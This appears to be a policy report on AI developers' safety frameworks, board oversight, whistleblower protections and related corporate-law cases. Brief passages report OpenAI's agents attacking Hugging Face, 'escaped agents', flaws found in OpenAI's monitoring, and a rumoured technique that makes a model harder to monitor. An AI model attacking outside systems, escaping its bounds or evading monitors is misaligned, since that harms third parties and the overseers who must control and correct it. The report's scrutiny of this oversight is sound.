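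| Outside testing | OpenAI works with third parties to test models and safeguards | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" |
| The Safety Advisory Group | Determines threats, whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether safeguards are sufficient | Does not assign the group these tasks |
| Models used inside the company | Covered | Mostly not covered |

The difference on outside testing is smaller than the table suggests. Stelling and colleagues read the older framework as committing OpenAI to outside tests of its safeguards only when it thinks they are necessary and good testers are available. The other three differences are more serious. The document written for the law mostly leaves out models still in testing, the kind that has caused OpenAI the most trouble, including the attack on Hugging Face.

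OpenAI kept the Preparedness Framework when it published the newer framework, and it used the older one to classify Astra. But the fines that Kodama and Chen describe for breaking a framework apply to the newer one, so OpenAI takes less legal risk if it drops a promise that appears only in the older one. *Not For Private Gain* notes that critics have also claimed OpenAI broke California's AI safety laws by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex.

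### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic had promised to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards, one of the most demanding commitments in the industry. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026, replaced this with a weaker promise to consider pausing, which depends partly on what competitors do. The board approves such changes after consulting the trustees, so the people best placed to defend the old promise were part of the procedure that removed it.

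Anthropic mainly argued that if a careful developer paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. One reviewer for the Future of Life Institute replied that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", and the index urges the company to restore the pledge. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped their promises to pause, according to the index. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), this finding suggests that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have a durable replacement.

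OpenAI's framework of April 2025 already let it take competitors' behaviour into account, and Google DeepMind added a similar provision that September, so Anthropic did not start this trend. Anthropic's own earlier policy also had an escape clause for the same situation. The reviewer has a stronger case that Anthropic set an example than that it caused the trend. Because Anthropic had a reputation for caution, its decision made it easier for other companies to defend the same step.

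Anthropic also handled the change more openly than some of its rivals. Stelling and colleagues contrast its long public explanation with revisions that xAI and Google DeepMind made without a clear justification. In its February 2025 draft framework, xAI committed to having outsiders test its safeguards and to notifying law enforcement immediately in certain cases. By August, it said only that it "may" do these things. Google DeepMind removed the names of the three councils that oversaw its framework, along with a numerical threshold for how much a model must speed up AI research to count as dangerous.

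Even a change as large as Anthropic's hardly affects the scores. Stelling and colleagues gave its earlier policy 50 per cent on the criterion for halting development. If all 65 criteria counted equally, which they do not, losing all of that 50 per cent would cut the overall score by less than one percentage point. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers, who choose their own weights, still gave Anthropic's framework a B− after the change, the best grade of the nine. The framework is unusually detailed, and detailed frameworks score well against a long list of criteria, in which the promise that would cost the company most is one item among dozens.

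### Can a company commit itself to a rule it may rewrite?

A promise limits a company only when the company would rather do something else. If it can then change the wording, the promise describes current policy but does little to restrict what the company does next. xAI's draft framework set specific danger thresholds, and Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the ones for hacking. The final framework, published in August, omitted them, according to Stelling and colleagues. xAI may have had technical reasons for removing the thresholds, but it did so before they could restrict its actions.

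Exceptions for competitors can have the same effect even if the promise is never rewritten. Suppose two developers each promise strict safeguards unless the other releases an equally dangerous model without them. If either one does so, the other may too, and both can say they kept their word. Both might keep their safeguards for years, but the promises would not hold them to those safeguards in a race, which is the situation that made the promises necessary.

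Companies reply that fixed rules become outdated, and OpenAI's experience supports this. Its Preparedness Framework was 17 months old when Astra reached the Critical level. OpenAI had said it would review the document at least once a year, yet the text still described a corporate structure that no longer existed. Rigid rules can also distort judgment. Anthropic said that burdensome requirements had given it a reason not to declare a threshold crossed.

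Stelling and colleagues distinguish two uses of a framework. A company can use it to work out how to manage a new kind of risk, in which case frequent revision is a good sign. Regulators and the public can use it to judge whether the company did what it said, which requires specific promises that stay unchanged long enough to check. Laws such as SB 53 largely assume the second use, but Stelling and colleagues think current frameworks are better suited to the first.

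Companies need to be able to change their rules, but that does not justify applying a looser rule at once to a model that is nearly ready for release. A developer could apply a stricter rule immediately and a looser one only to models it has not yet begun to train. It could then correct mistakes with much less temptation to rewrite a rule for the sake of one product. The developer might sometimes have to delay a model under a rule it sincerely believed was wrong, but a company that never accepts such delays is keeping its promises only when they are convenient.

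A promise that the company can rewrite still has some value. It applies until the company changes it, and if the change is public, critics can compare the two versions.

### Do companies with stronger oversight keep more promises?

These studies record which procedures a company describes, and sometimes whether it published evidence of having followed them. They do not record what management wanted to do, who objected, or what would have happened without the board or safety team, so they cannot show that either one made the company keep its word.

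Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI's board committee and Safety Advisory Group 90 per cent each. Yet OpenAI had both bodies when its agents attacked Hugging Face. This does not show that such bodies are useless, because OpenAI builds some of the most capable models in the world and so has more chances of a serious accident than a smaller company with no committee.

A simple comparison of scores would be misleading for similar reasons. Wang and colleagues found that the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for safe AI development, had the six highest scores, averaging 74 per cent against 41 per cent for the other ten companies. Membership may have helped, because the forum publishes guidance on meeting such commitments, but its members are also large companies with the staff to write long policy documents. G42 scored higher than Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI on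 governance, perhaps because a company further from the frontier can promise more without expecting to have to act on it.

The scoring studies come closest to testing conduct when they assess how companies treat staff. The Future of Life Institute asked its reviewers to consider companies' whistleblowing policies alongside their record of treating people who raise concerns. Reviewers found that the record did not match the policy at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba Cloud. Meta's written policy was reasonable, but the company was enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. Three of the four indicators behind the governance grade in the institute's index concern whistleblowing, so the grade reflects the protection of employees more than a board's ability to stop a release.

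To measure the effect of internal overseers, researchers would need a dated list of promises and a record of each time keeping one conflicted with the company's business interests. They could then check whether companies whose boards or safety teams can block a release kept more of their promises. Even with full access, they could compare only about five leading developers, which differ in leadership, finances and technology as well as governance.

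## Surveys, experiments and records from other industries

Five leading developers are too few to show whether internal overseers make companies keep their promises. Researchers who study fraud, whistleblowing and product safety in other industries have much larger samples, including 216 corporate frauds and more than a million hotline reports. But the companies in those samples mostly operated under laws and inspections that AI developers do not face. Surveys of AI experts and staff cover AI developers directly, although their samples are small or uncertain.

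### What experts recommended in 2023

*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey from spring 2023, before any developer had published a safety framework. The researchers sent 50 statements about what developers should do to 92 experts at AI companies, universities, nonprofits and other organisations, and 51 (55.4 per cent) replied. They rated the statements on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and an average of 85 per cent agreed with each statement. Some statements were optional, so fewer people answered them.

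| What a developer should do | Agreed | Disagreed | Number who answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have a permanent board committee that oversees risk management | 81% | 5% | 37 |
| Have a senior executive responsible for risk management | 79% | 3% | 38 |
| Have an internal audit team, independent of senior management, that reports to the board | 86% | 6% | 51 |
| Pause development on detecting sufficiently dangerous capabilities | 92% | 4% | 51 |
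| Treat models used inside the company much like released ones, with a risk assessment first | 78% | 8% | 36 |

The answers show what these experts thought wise in principle, not whether the practices work. People can easily agree that a company should pause when a model is "sufficiently" dangerous, because the wording doesn't specify who decides or how long the pause lasts. Respondents who worked at developers supported the pause less strongly than the others, averaging 1.4 against 1.9 on a scale from −2 to 2, though the gap could be due to chance.

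Even if all 41 people who did not reply had opposed internal audit, 44 of the 92 people invited would still have supported it. The choice of whom to invite probably matters more than the missing replies. Schuett and colleagues favoured people with a record in AI safety and governance, and Jonas Schuett is a leading advocate of internal audit.

In 2023 they found no public sign that any developer had a board risk committee, a chief risk officer or an internal audit team. OpenAI and Anthropic have since set up board committees concerned with safety, and Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer. Internal audit had the most support of the three, but Stelling and colleagues gave most of the companies they scored a zero for it. Committees may have been easier to set up because they take up only a few directors' time, while internal auditors would need access to records across the company.

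None of the 50 statements mentioned whistleblowers. When Schuett and colleagues asked what was missing, one respondent suggested that developers should protect them adequately.

### Whether staff trust the channels they have

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports insiders who raise concerns, invites staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta to take an anonymous survey about concerns they could raise, barriers to speaking up and the channels open to them. It screens out impostors partly by asking questions that only an insider could answer. Every question is optional, including the one about the respondent's employer. Because respondents volunteer, AIWI will probably be unable to give a meaningful response rate, and staff who distrust their employer may be more likely to take part. AIWI promised a report, but its survey page had no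 results in June 2026.

AIWI's interviews give some idea of what the survey might find. *Call on AI Companies*, a post urging developers to publish their whistleblowing policies, reports that many current and former insiders did not know, understand or trust their company's reporting system. One felt uninformed about the procedures and uncomfortable asking about them. Asking how to report a safety breach hints that there is one, so a developer that waits for employees to ask will lose some reports. It could easily avoid this by explaining the procedure to everyone.

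*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a Movchan Agency survey in which 82 per cent of AI workers said they had kept quiet in an internal meeting because raising a concern felt professionally risky. But the concern could be about safety, capability or accuracy, so the figure includes people who let an exaggerated sales claim pass. "AI workers" is also a much wider group than the staff of the leading developers. The reasons respondents gave are more useful than the total. Some 42 per cent feared that the industry would blacklist them, and 40 per cent feared losing shares. A law that stops an employer from punishing a whistleblower does little to stop other employers from refusing to hire that person.

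Fear of reporting is common in other work too. In Outten & Golden's *National Survey Signals Workplace Ethics Are Near an Inflection Point* (2026), one third of respondents said that fear of the consequences would stop them from reporting misconduct. The survey covered more than 1,000 Americans, and the law firm represents whistleblowers. Its figure is not comparable with Movchan's, because the survey asked what people expected to do about misconduct, while Movchan asked whether they had ever kept quiet in a meeting.

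Employees may reasonably distrust a reporting channel that leads to the wrong person. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), one company listed only its human resources department and a public authority as recipients of reports, so its employees had no listed route to the directors. Another company listed both of these as well as a board member or committee, its chief compliance or risk officer, its lawyers and an independent outsider. OpenAI's channels ran through its legal team, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, and that team would also have to defend the company in any dispute over a complaint.

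People who report a problem outside their company have usually raised it internally first. *Call on AI Companies* reports that three quarters of those who received whistleblower awards from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had done so. All six named whistleblowers from AI and big technology companies whose cases AIWI published in 2026 had also done so. Neither group includes employees whose managers fixed the problem or employees who gave up. AIWI also selected its six named and 16 anonymous cases from more than 70, so its claim that every named case led to some change at the company does not show what usually happens.

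### Paying people to report their manager

Laboratory experiments avoid one problem with these records, because researchers can see every offence and every decision to stay silent. For *Motivating Whistleblowers* (2020), Butler, Serra and Spagnolo recruited 471 participants at the University of California, Santa Barbara, and put some of them into small firms, each with a manager and two employees. Six other people in every session played the public. The members of each firm first solved puzzles for shared pay, which made them more willing to cooperate.

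The manager could then double the firm's shared fund by solving difficult sums or by "breaking the law", which cost each member of the public $1. Employees each received a quarter of the fund, so they gained from the offence. Before learning what the manager had done, they said whether they would report lawbreaking. Reporting cost the employee $2.50 and the manager $7, and did not compensate the public. Similarly, a developer's staff who own shares may profit from a broken safety commitment while strangers bear the risk.

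Butler and colleagues offered some employees a $5 reward, so reporting earned them $2.50 instead of costing them $2.50. In some sessions, members of the public could send a smiling or frowning face to whoever reported. They also varied whether members of the public knew that the manager's offence cost them money. The table gives the share of employees who said they would report.

| Reward? | Could the public send faces? | Public unaware of its losses | Public aware of its losses |
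|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 19% | 23% |
| No | Yes | 9% | 18% |
| Yes | No | 59% | 21% |
| Yes | Yes | 40% | 57% |

Across sessions, about a third of employees were willing to report. When the public did not know about its losses, a reward roughly tripled or quadrupled the share willing to report. When the public did know, the reward worked only if the public could also show its approval. Butler and colleagues had expected a reward to make whistleblowers look greedy and so make approval less motivating, but found no sign of this. They could only guess why the reward failed when the public knew about its losses but had no way to respond.

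Each percentage in the table is based on only 20 to 34 employees, so small differences mean little. The fall from 19 to 9 per cent, for example, is from five people out of 26 to two out of 22. In the pooled results, which are more reliable, the chance of public judgment lowered reporting by about 16 percentage points when the harm was hidden and raised it by about the same amount when the harm was known.

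That result bears on when AI staff are likely to speak up. If a developer skips a promised test and nothing goes wrong, nobody outside the company suffers a loss, and an employee who reports it may expect colleagues and strangers to see them as a troublemaker. After an accident, the same report may look brave, but it comes too late to prevent the harm. A developer could reduce this problem by keeping the reporter's name from colleagues, or by explaining to colleagues what the skipped test was meant to catch.

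Only about 8 per cent of the 103 managers broke the law, too few to show whether rewards for employees deterred managers from doing so. A developer might also worry that cash would encourage staff to inform on one another for profit. Kelly, Lennard and Tian found that rewards that benefit others made people more willing to report inside an organisation, and motivated them no less than cash did. A company could therefore try offering charity donations instead.

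### Why the stakes differ

Participants in Santa Barbara earned $29 on average and risked $2.50 by reporting. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million of shares by refusing to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he left OpenAI in 2024. That sum is about 800,000 times what a participant risked and, according to AIWI, 85 per cent of his family's net worth. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, but he could not have counted on that when he refused.

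Participants in the experiment also knew what they stood to lose. An employee at a real company has to guess, and can guess wrong even when they think they are doing their job. Mikita Balesni, one of the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in autumn 2026, says the company told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, reports his account in an opinion article written with two others. OpenAI attributes the dismissals to mishandled information.

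Butler and colleagues also deliberately removed two difficulties. They told employees plainly when a manager's act broke the law, whereas OpenAI's responders had to decide in June 2026 whether unusual network activity mattered. They also counted only one randomly chosen employee's decision, so nobody could leave the reporting to a colleague. At a developer, hundreds of people may see the same warning and each assume that someone else has reported it. The experiment therefore supports the claim that payment and expected approval affect reporting more strongly than it supports a prediction that a third of AI staff would report a breach.

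### Who exposed corporate fraud

Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied real cases with much larger stakes in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), tracing how 216 alleged frauds at large American companies came to light. Employees exposed about 18 per cent of them, as Butler and colleagues report, which was more than either the companies' auditors or the SEC exposed.

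Financial rewards seemed to make employees much more likely to expose fraud. The False Claims Act lets a private person sue a company that has defrauded the US government and keep up to 30 per cent of what the government recovers. Employees exposed 41 per cent of frauds where that law could apply and 14 per cent where it could not.

The comparison rests on few cases. If all three percentages describe the same 216 frauds, the law could have applied to only about 32 of them, and employees exposed about 13 of those. Many frauds against the government involve medical bills, which leave records that a clerk can copy, so the industry may explain part of the gap. The comparison also necessarily excludes frauds that remain hidden. The laboratory results point in the same direction and don't have these problems, so it is more likely that the rewards themselves had some effect.

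Copying such rewards for AI safety would be difficult because a skipped safety test, unlike a fraud, usually produces no sum to recover. If California paid whistleblowers 30 per cent of the maximum fine for a breach of a safety framework, the reward would be $300,000, less than a sixth of what Kokotajlo had at risk. That might persuade a junior employee with few shares to report a breach, but probably not the senior researcher who knows most.

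### Why more reports can be a good sign

Fraud cases reach the public after a company's own controls have failed. To study those controls, Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch obtained records of more than a million internal reports from NAVEX Global, a company that runs hotlines for other businesses. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), they found that American public companies with more internal reports later faced fewer government fines and serious lawsuits. According to an earlier summary in Harvard Business Review, companies one standard deviation higher in hotline use had 6.9 per cent fewer pending lawsuits over three years and paid 20.4 per cent less in settlements.

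A company with more internal reports can have fewer problems that its managers don't know about. Many managers would expect the opposite, since a report usually means that something has gone wrong. But the number of reports depends both on how many problems a company has and on how willing its staff are to mention them. If staff at one company report 70 of its 100 problems and staff at another report six of 60, the first company has more than eleven times as many reports, but its managers are unaware of 30 problems, compared with 54 at the second. Managers can fix a problem they hear about before a customer or regulator finds it.

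The records cannot show that hotline reports prevented lawsuits. A well-run company may both encourage reports and break fewer laws. A company that expects to be sued may also receive fewer reports because its lawyers discourage staff from putting complaints in writing. Stubben and Welch looked at lawsuits and fines that came after the reports, which helps with the second problem, but a company often sees a lawsuit coming long before anyone files it. Many hotline reports also concern disputes between colleagues, which have little to do with dangerous products.

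A year without a single safety report should therefore worry an AI developer's directors. They would learn more by asking what share of reports led to a change, how long each took to reach someone with authority, and whether the people who made them still work there. AIWI's *AI Companies* urges developers to publish figures on the reports they receive and resolve. These figures would let outsiders begin a study like Stubben and Welch's. A developer that published a high number, however, would need to explain why it was not an admission of wrongdoing.

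### Blue Bell's directors and food safety

A report helps only if it reaches someone who has to act on it. Under Delaware's *Caremark* doctrine, which dates from a 1996 case, directors breach their duty if they make no good-faith effort to set up a system for learning about serious problems, or if they consciously ignore problems that the system reveals. The judge in *Caremark* thought this was perhaps the hardest claim in corporate law for a shareholder to win, and courts dismissed nearly all such claims for two decades.

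*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) revived the doctrine. Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas company, made only ice cream. In 2015 its products caused a listeria outbreak in which three people died. The company recalled everything it sold, closed its plants, laid off more than a third of its workers and had to raise emergency money from an investor. A shareholder sued the directors on the company's behalf.

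According to the complaint, the board had no committee on food safety, no regular time to discuss it and no rule requiring managers to report problems. Managers had received several alarming test results and inspection reports in earlier years. The board's minutes contained some favourable news about food safety but no sign that anyone had told the board about those results and reports.

Blue Bell replied that its plants had followed food regulations, that inspectors visited them and that managers regularly briefed the board on operations. The Delaware Supreme Court held that managers' efforts to follow the rules did not amount to oversight by directors. Food safety was "mission critical" for a company that sold only food, the court reasoned, so its directors had to make a good-faith effort to monitor it themselves. In letting the case proceed, the court assumed the allegations were true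 but did not decide whether they were. The parties later settled for $60 million.

Blue Bell's board had never asked for test results, so managers broke no rule by keeping them from the board. The earlier example assumed that managers passed on half of all reports, but at Blue Bell the share would have been close to zero. The ruling makes it harder for directors to protect themselves by staying uninformed.

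### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Boeing's directors faced a similar claim after two crashes. In 2011 the company was losing orders to a new Airbus model and decided to update its 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. The resulting 737 MAX had software that could push the nose down in response to a faulty reading from a single sensor. A Lion Air flight crashed in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. Two public pension funds led a suit against the directors on the company's behalf.

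In September 2021 the Delaware Court of Chancery allowed the main claim against Boeing's directors to go ahead. On the facts alleged, no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, the audit committee concentrated on financial risks, the directors did not discuss safety regularly, and the company had no procedure for bringing employees' safety complaints to them. The court also thought it plausible that the directors had ignored the warning of the first crash, because they had treated it mainly as a publicity and litigation problem and left the aircraft in service. As in the Blue Bell case, the allegations never went to trial.

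Boeing's directors settled for $237.5 million without admitting wrongdoing, and their insurers paid. The company agreed to add a director with experience in aviation, engineering or product safety. It also agreed to appoint an ombudsperson to whom employees doing certification work for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) could report pressure from managers. The board had already created a safety committee in 2019, after the second crash.

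These changes did not solve Boeing's problems. In January 2024, less than two years after the court approved the settlement, a panel blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in flight because Boeing had delivered the aircraft without the bolts that should have secured it. An expert panel convened by the FAA reported the following month that senior managers and other staff saw the company's safety culture differently, and that some employees hesitated to report problems for fear of retaliation. A new committee and an experienced director can do little about defects that employees are reluctant to report.

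Boeing then said that reports to its internal "Speak Up" system had risen by more than 500 per cent in the first two months of 2024. The increase followed a public accident and repeated appeals from management, so it could reflect greater trust, greater alarm or both. For this reason, no one can use Stubben and Welch's result to judge a company by a change in its hotline numbers.

### What carries over to AI developers

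Model safety is at least as central to OpenAI and Anthropic as food safety was to Blue Bell, since nearly everything they sell depends on their models. A court would find the comparison harder to apply to Alphabet or Meta, which earn most of their money from advertising. Boeing rushed to match Airbus much as AI developers race each other, and directors in both industries depend on engineers to report problems.

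OpenAI and Anthropic would probably satisfy the basic duty through their board committees on safety. The duty requires a sincere attempt at oversight, so directors would usually not be liable if their committee met regularly and believed a misleading briefing. A shareholder would have a better case if the minutes showed that directors had heard about escaped agents and taken no interest.

Senior managers may face similar claims. In a 2023 case about McDonald's, a Delaware judge held that corporate officers also have a duty to oversee their own areas of the business and pass serious warnings upward. If this duty applies to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, that person would have a legal reason to tell the board about a problem even if the chief executive wanted to keep it quiet.

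Food and aviation have detailed safety rules that companies did not write. That matters in court because judges are much more willing to find a failure of oversight when a company has broken the law. In 2022 the Court of Chancery dismissed a claim against the directors of SolarWinds, a software company whose product hackers had used to break into its customers' systems. On the facts alleged, the directors had supervised cybersecurity poorly, but the shareholders could not show that the company had broken a law or that the directors had acted in bad faith.

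SB 53 brings AI developers somewhat closer to Blue Bell's position because it requires them to follow their own safety frameworks. A board that never checked whether the company was following its framework would now be ignoring a legal requirement as well as a business risk. But the company can lower that standard by rewriting the framework.

Inspectors had visited Blue Bell's plants and recorded problems before anyone died, and those records later helped the shareholder's case. No public authority inspects AI developers in the same way. Even the FAA had left much of the 737 MAX's certification to Boeing's own employees, which is closer to AI developers' current arrangement. Food and rail workers also have federal protection against retaliation, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*. A bill to protect AI staff was still pending in November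 2026, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

Harm from AI models is also harder to trace. Laboratories matched the listeria in patients to Blue Bell's plants, and investigators recovered the flight recorders from both aircraft. If a model helps someone plan an attack, investigators may never learn which model was used, or whether a promised safeguard would have stopped the attack.

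Finally, these claims belong to the company, so a shareholder has to show that the company lost money. Blue Bell nearly ran out of cash, and the grounding of the 737 MAX cost Boeing about $20 billion. Anthropic's listing has given it many more shareholders who might sue over a loss like that, but they would have nothing to recover if a release endangered the public and made a profit.

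## Secrecy and public accountability: what employees may disclose and what outsiders can check

Nearly all the evidence about an AI developer's safety decisions is on the developer's own computers, whereas investigators of Blue Bell and Boeing had evidence from food inspectors and flight recorders that the companies did not control. Publishing some of the AI developer's evidence could help someone steal or misuse a model. But the confidentiality rules that protect such information often cover almost everything an employee learns at work, including any breach of a safety commitment.

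### Four kinds of information

Most of a developer's secrets are model weights and security details, training methods, findings about dangerous capabilities, or facts about compliance, such as whether staff ran a promised test and who approved the release. The table shows a reasonable way to decide who could safely learn each kind.

| Information | Harm that disclosure could do | Public | Regulator | Outside assessor | Board |
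|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights and security details | A thief could copy the model or defeat its protection | The general level of security | Security reviews, but not the weights | Supervised use on company equipment | Security reviews and known weaknesses |
| Training methods | Rivals could copy costly research, and careless ones could build dangerous models sooner | A broad outline | Whatever affects a particular danger, in confidence | The methods behind the models under review | Any method that makes a model harder to control |
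| Findings on dangerous capabilities | Detailed results could instruct attackers | The conclusion and how sure the company is | Full results, held securely | Full results and the means to repeat the tests | The conclusion, the doubts and any dissent |
| Facts about compliance | Embarrassment, lawsuits and lost sales | Nearly everything | Everything, with the records | Everything, with the records | Everything, before the release |

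Outsiders can check a company's safety promises without a copy of the model's weights by testing the model on the company's own computers. METR and Redwood Research did this when they reviewed OpenAI's monitoring in July and August 2026. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, their two researchers worked under escort on OpenAI devices that "never left the premises".

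Developers say little about how they train their models. Stanford CRFM, a research centre that rates developers' openness, gives OpenAI a zero in its *OpenAI Transparency Report* for explaining how it acquired its training data. OpenAI had named only broad sources, such as public web pages and material from partners. Commercial secrecy is a fair reason to withhold such details, but a training method can also weaken safety. Not For Private Gain repeats a rumour that Astra uses a technique that makes it smarter and cheaper but harder to monitor. If the rumour is true, OpenAI could tell its board and a regulator how much harder monitoring had become without revealing the technique to rivals.

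It is usually safe to publish the finding that a model has a dangerous capability, but often not the details behind it. If people know that a model gives novices real help with biological weapons, they can prepare. Publishing the questions that drew out that help, along with the model's answers, would give readers instructions for making such weapons.

Facts about whether a company has kept its safety commitments are the least dangerous to publish and the most useful for checking those commitments. In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI named the government institutes and private laboratories that had tested its o3 model before release, and said these testers had received both early versions and the final candidates. That information would not have helped an attacker. There are exceptions. For example, a company that announces that its monitors are switched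 off tells attackers when to strike, so it could reasonably fix the monitors before publishing.

Real documents mix these kinds of information. A memo approving a release might contain a signature, a test result and a description of an unpatched security flaw. If the company keeps the whole memo secret because of the flaw, it also hides the signature and the test result.

### A skipped test

Suppose a developer's published framework promises to test whether each new model could help someone make a biological weapon. The test takes ten days, but a rival is about to launch, so a vice-president approves the release based on results from an earlier version. An engineer notices that nobody has tested the final version.

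The board can safely hear everything, including the vice-president's name and reasons. It can order the company to wait ten days, but only if the report arrives before the release. If the report arrives a week after the release, the directors can still withdraw the model or discipline somebody, but people will already have used it.

A regulator would want the approval record, the dates and the earlier results. It can keep these confidential, demand more documents and seek a fine. The regulator will probably take months, so its main value is making the next vice-president more careful.

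An outside assessor could run the missing test and find out whether skipping it mattered. The assessor would need the final model, the test and somebody willing to explain what happened. A board without technical staff could not answer that question alone, and a regulator might hire the same assessor.

The public needs to know only that the company released the model without running the promised test on the final version. Customers, investors and legislators could act on that, and it would not help anyone build a weapon. If the company feared that the news would encourage people to try the model on dangerous questions, it could run the test immediately and disclose the missed test and the later one together.

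The public often cannot tell whether an AI company skipped a safety test or ran it without publishing the results. DeepSeek released its v3.2 model in December 2025 with documentation that mentioned no safety tests. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* points out that the company may have run tests and kept the results to itself, "but we have no way to know". Only an insider could have said whether it did, and what insiders may disclose depends on their contracts and the law.

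### Contracts that silenced former staff

Until May 2024, when Vox revealed the terms, OpenAI's exit papers included a lifelong non-disparagement agreement and forbade departing employees to mention that it existed. Anyone who refused to sign risked losing vested shares, which were often worth millions of dollars. When former employees said little, outsiders could not tell whether they had no complaints or were afraid of losing their shares.

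Sam Altman said that he was embarrassed and had not known about the clause. Vox then published company documents bearing his signature that gave OpenAI broad power to take shares back. His signature does not prove that he knew, because chief executives sign many documents they have not read closely. According to Al-Wafd's *OpenAI تلغي اتفاقية مثيرة للجدل مع الموظفين*, OpenAI told former staff that it had never cancelled anyone's vested shares and never would, whether or not they had signed. Even if OpenAI never cancelled any shares, the threat of doing so could keep people quiet.

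OpenAI also released former employees from their promise not to criticise the company, unless it had made the same promise to them. Senior people who negotiate their exits are more likely to have such mutual agreements, so the exception may cover some of those who know most. In August 2024 Altman said that OpenAI had removed the non-disparagement clauses so that staff would feel comfortable raising concerns (The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*).

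Anthropic had also used non-disparagement agreements, though on a smaller scale. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, acknowledged on the forum LessWrong in July 2024 that some severance agreements had included non-disparagement terms. He said that Anthropic had never tied them to vested shares, but that even this limited use conflicted with its mission. He said the company was removing the terms and would not enforce them against anyone who raised safety concerns. He also regretted that some agreements had left people unsure whether they could say they had signed one. Anthropic acknowledged all this only after a forum user raised the matter publicly.

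On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind, and six withheld their names. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protection was too narrow because it mostly covers illegal acts, while no law yet covered many of the dangers that worried them. They asked developers for four things:

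- no agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and no loss of vested shares for such criticism
- a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation
- freedom to raise concerns with those bodies and the public, as long as trade secrets stay protected
- no retaliation against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed

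Companies object most to the last demand, because it leaves an employee to judge when the other channels have failed. The signatories accepted that people should first use an adequate anonymous process if one exists. In the example, the engineer would go to the board and a regulator, and speak publicly about the skipped test only if neither responded.

A month later, The Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) about OpenAI's agreements. They alleged that the company had required staff to get its consent before giving information to federal authorities and to waive their right to whistleblower rewards. An SEC rule forbids anyone to impede reports of possible securities law violations, and it applies to private companies as well as listed ones. OpenAI replied that its policy protected employees' right to make such reports.

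### What California protects

SB 53 gives its fullest protection to employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. According to Kodama and Chen, such an employee may report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or another employee in such a role who has power to investigate. The report must concern a breach of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe this, and the developer may not use a contract or policy to prevent the report. But most safety failures fall far short of a catastrophic risk, which the statute defines as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

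Other staff in California rely on section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code, an older law that protects any employee who reports a suspected legal violation to the government or to someone at the company with authority to deal with it. Since SB 53 makes a developer's published framework binding, skipping a test promised there breaks the law, and any employee could report it. If the promise appears only in a voluntary policy, an employee may have nothing illegal to report. Employees therefore need to know which document contains a promise to tell whether the law protects a report about it.

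Section 1102.5 also lets employers act against staff who violate trade secret protections. Federal law protects people who give a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected violation. The fact that nobody ran a test is unlikely to be a trade secret, but the documents that prove it may contain trade secrets.

SB 53 requires large developers to give risk staff a way to report anonymously inside the company, and to give the person who reported monthly updates on the investigation. At least once a quarter, the company must also share these reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except anyone a report accuses. This partly bypasses managers who don't want to pass a report on. Quarterly briefings are slow, though, and a report filed just after one might not reach the board until the model is already on sale.

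To protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, a developer may redact parts of the documents that SB 53 requires it to publish. It must describe what it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years, so the state can later check whether a redaction was justified. Large developers also send officials summaries that the public does not see, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally.

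SB 53's fines do not cover retaliation, so an employee who suffers it has to sue. Once the employee shows that their report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report. That standard helps an employee whose managers give vague reasons for a dismissal.

### Europe, other states and Congress

Article 87 of the European Union's AI Act extends the EU's general whistleblower directive to breaches of the Act, and its protections became enforceable in August 2026 for staff whose contracts fall under EU law. Unlike California's law, the directive covers contractors, former staff and job applicants as well as employees, and protects people who go public with good reason to believe that the danger is imminent or after the authorities have failed to act in time. An engineer in Paris might therefore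 be able to tell a newspaper about the skipped test, while a colleague in San Francisco could not.

Kodama and Chen note that developers that signed the EU's Code of Practice also promised not to retaliate against anyone who gives the authorities information about serious risks, and to remind their staff of that promise every year. The European AI Office takes reports through an online tool. Many of Google DeepMind's employees work in London, outside the EU, but British law protects workers who report dangers to health and safety even if nobody has broken a law.

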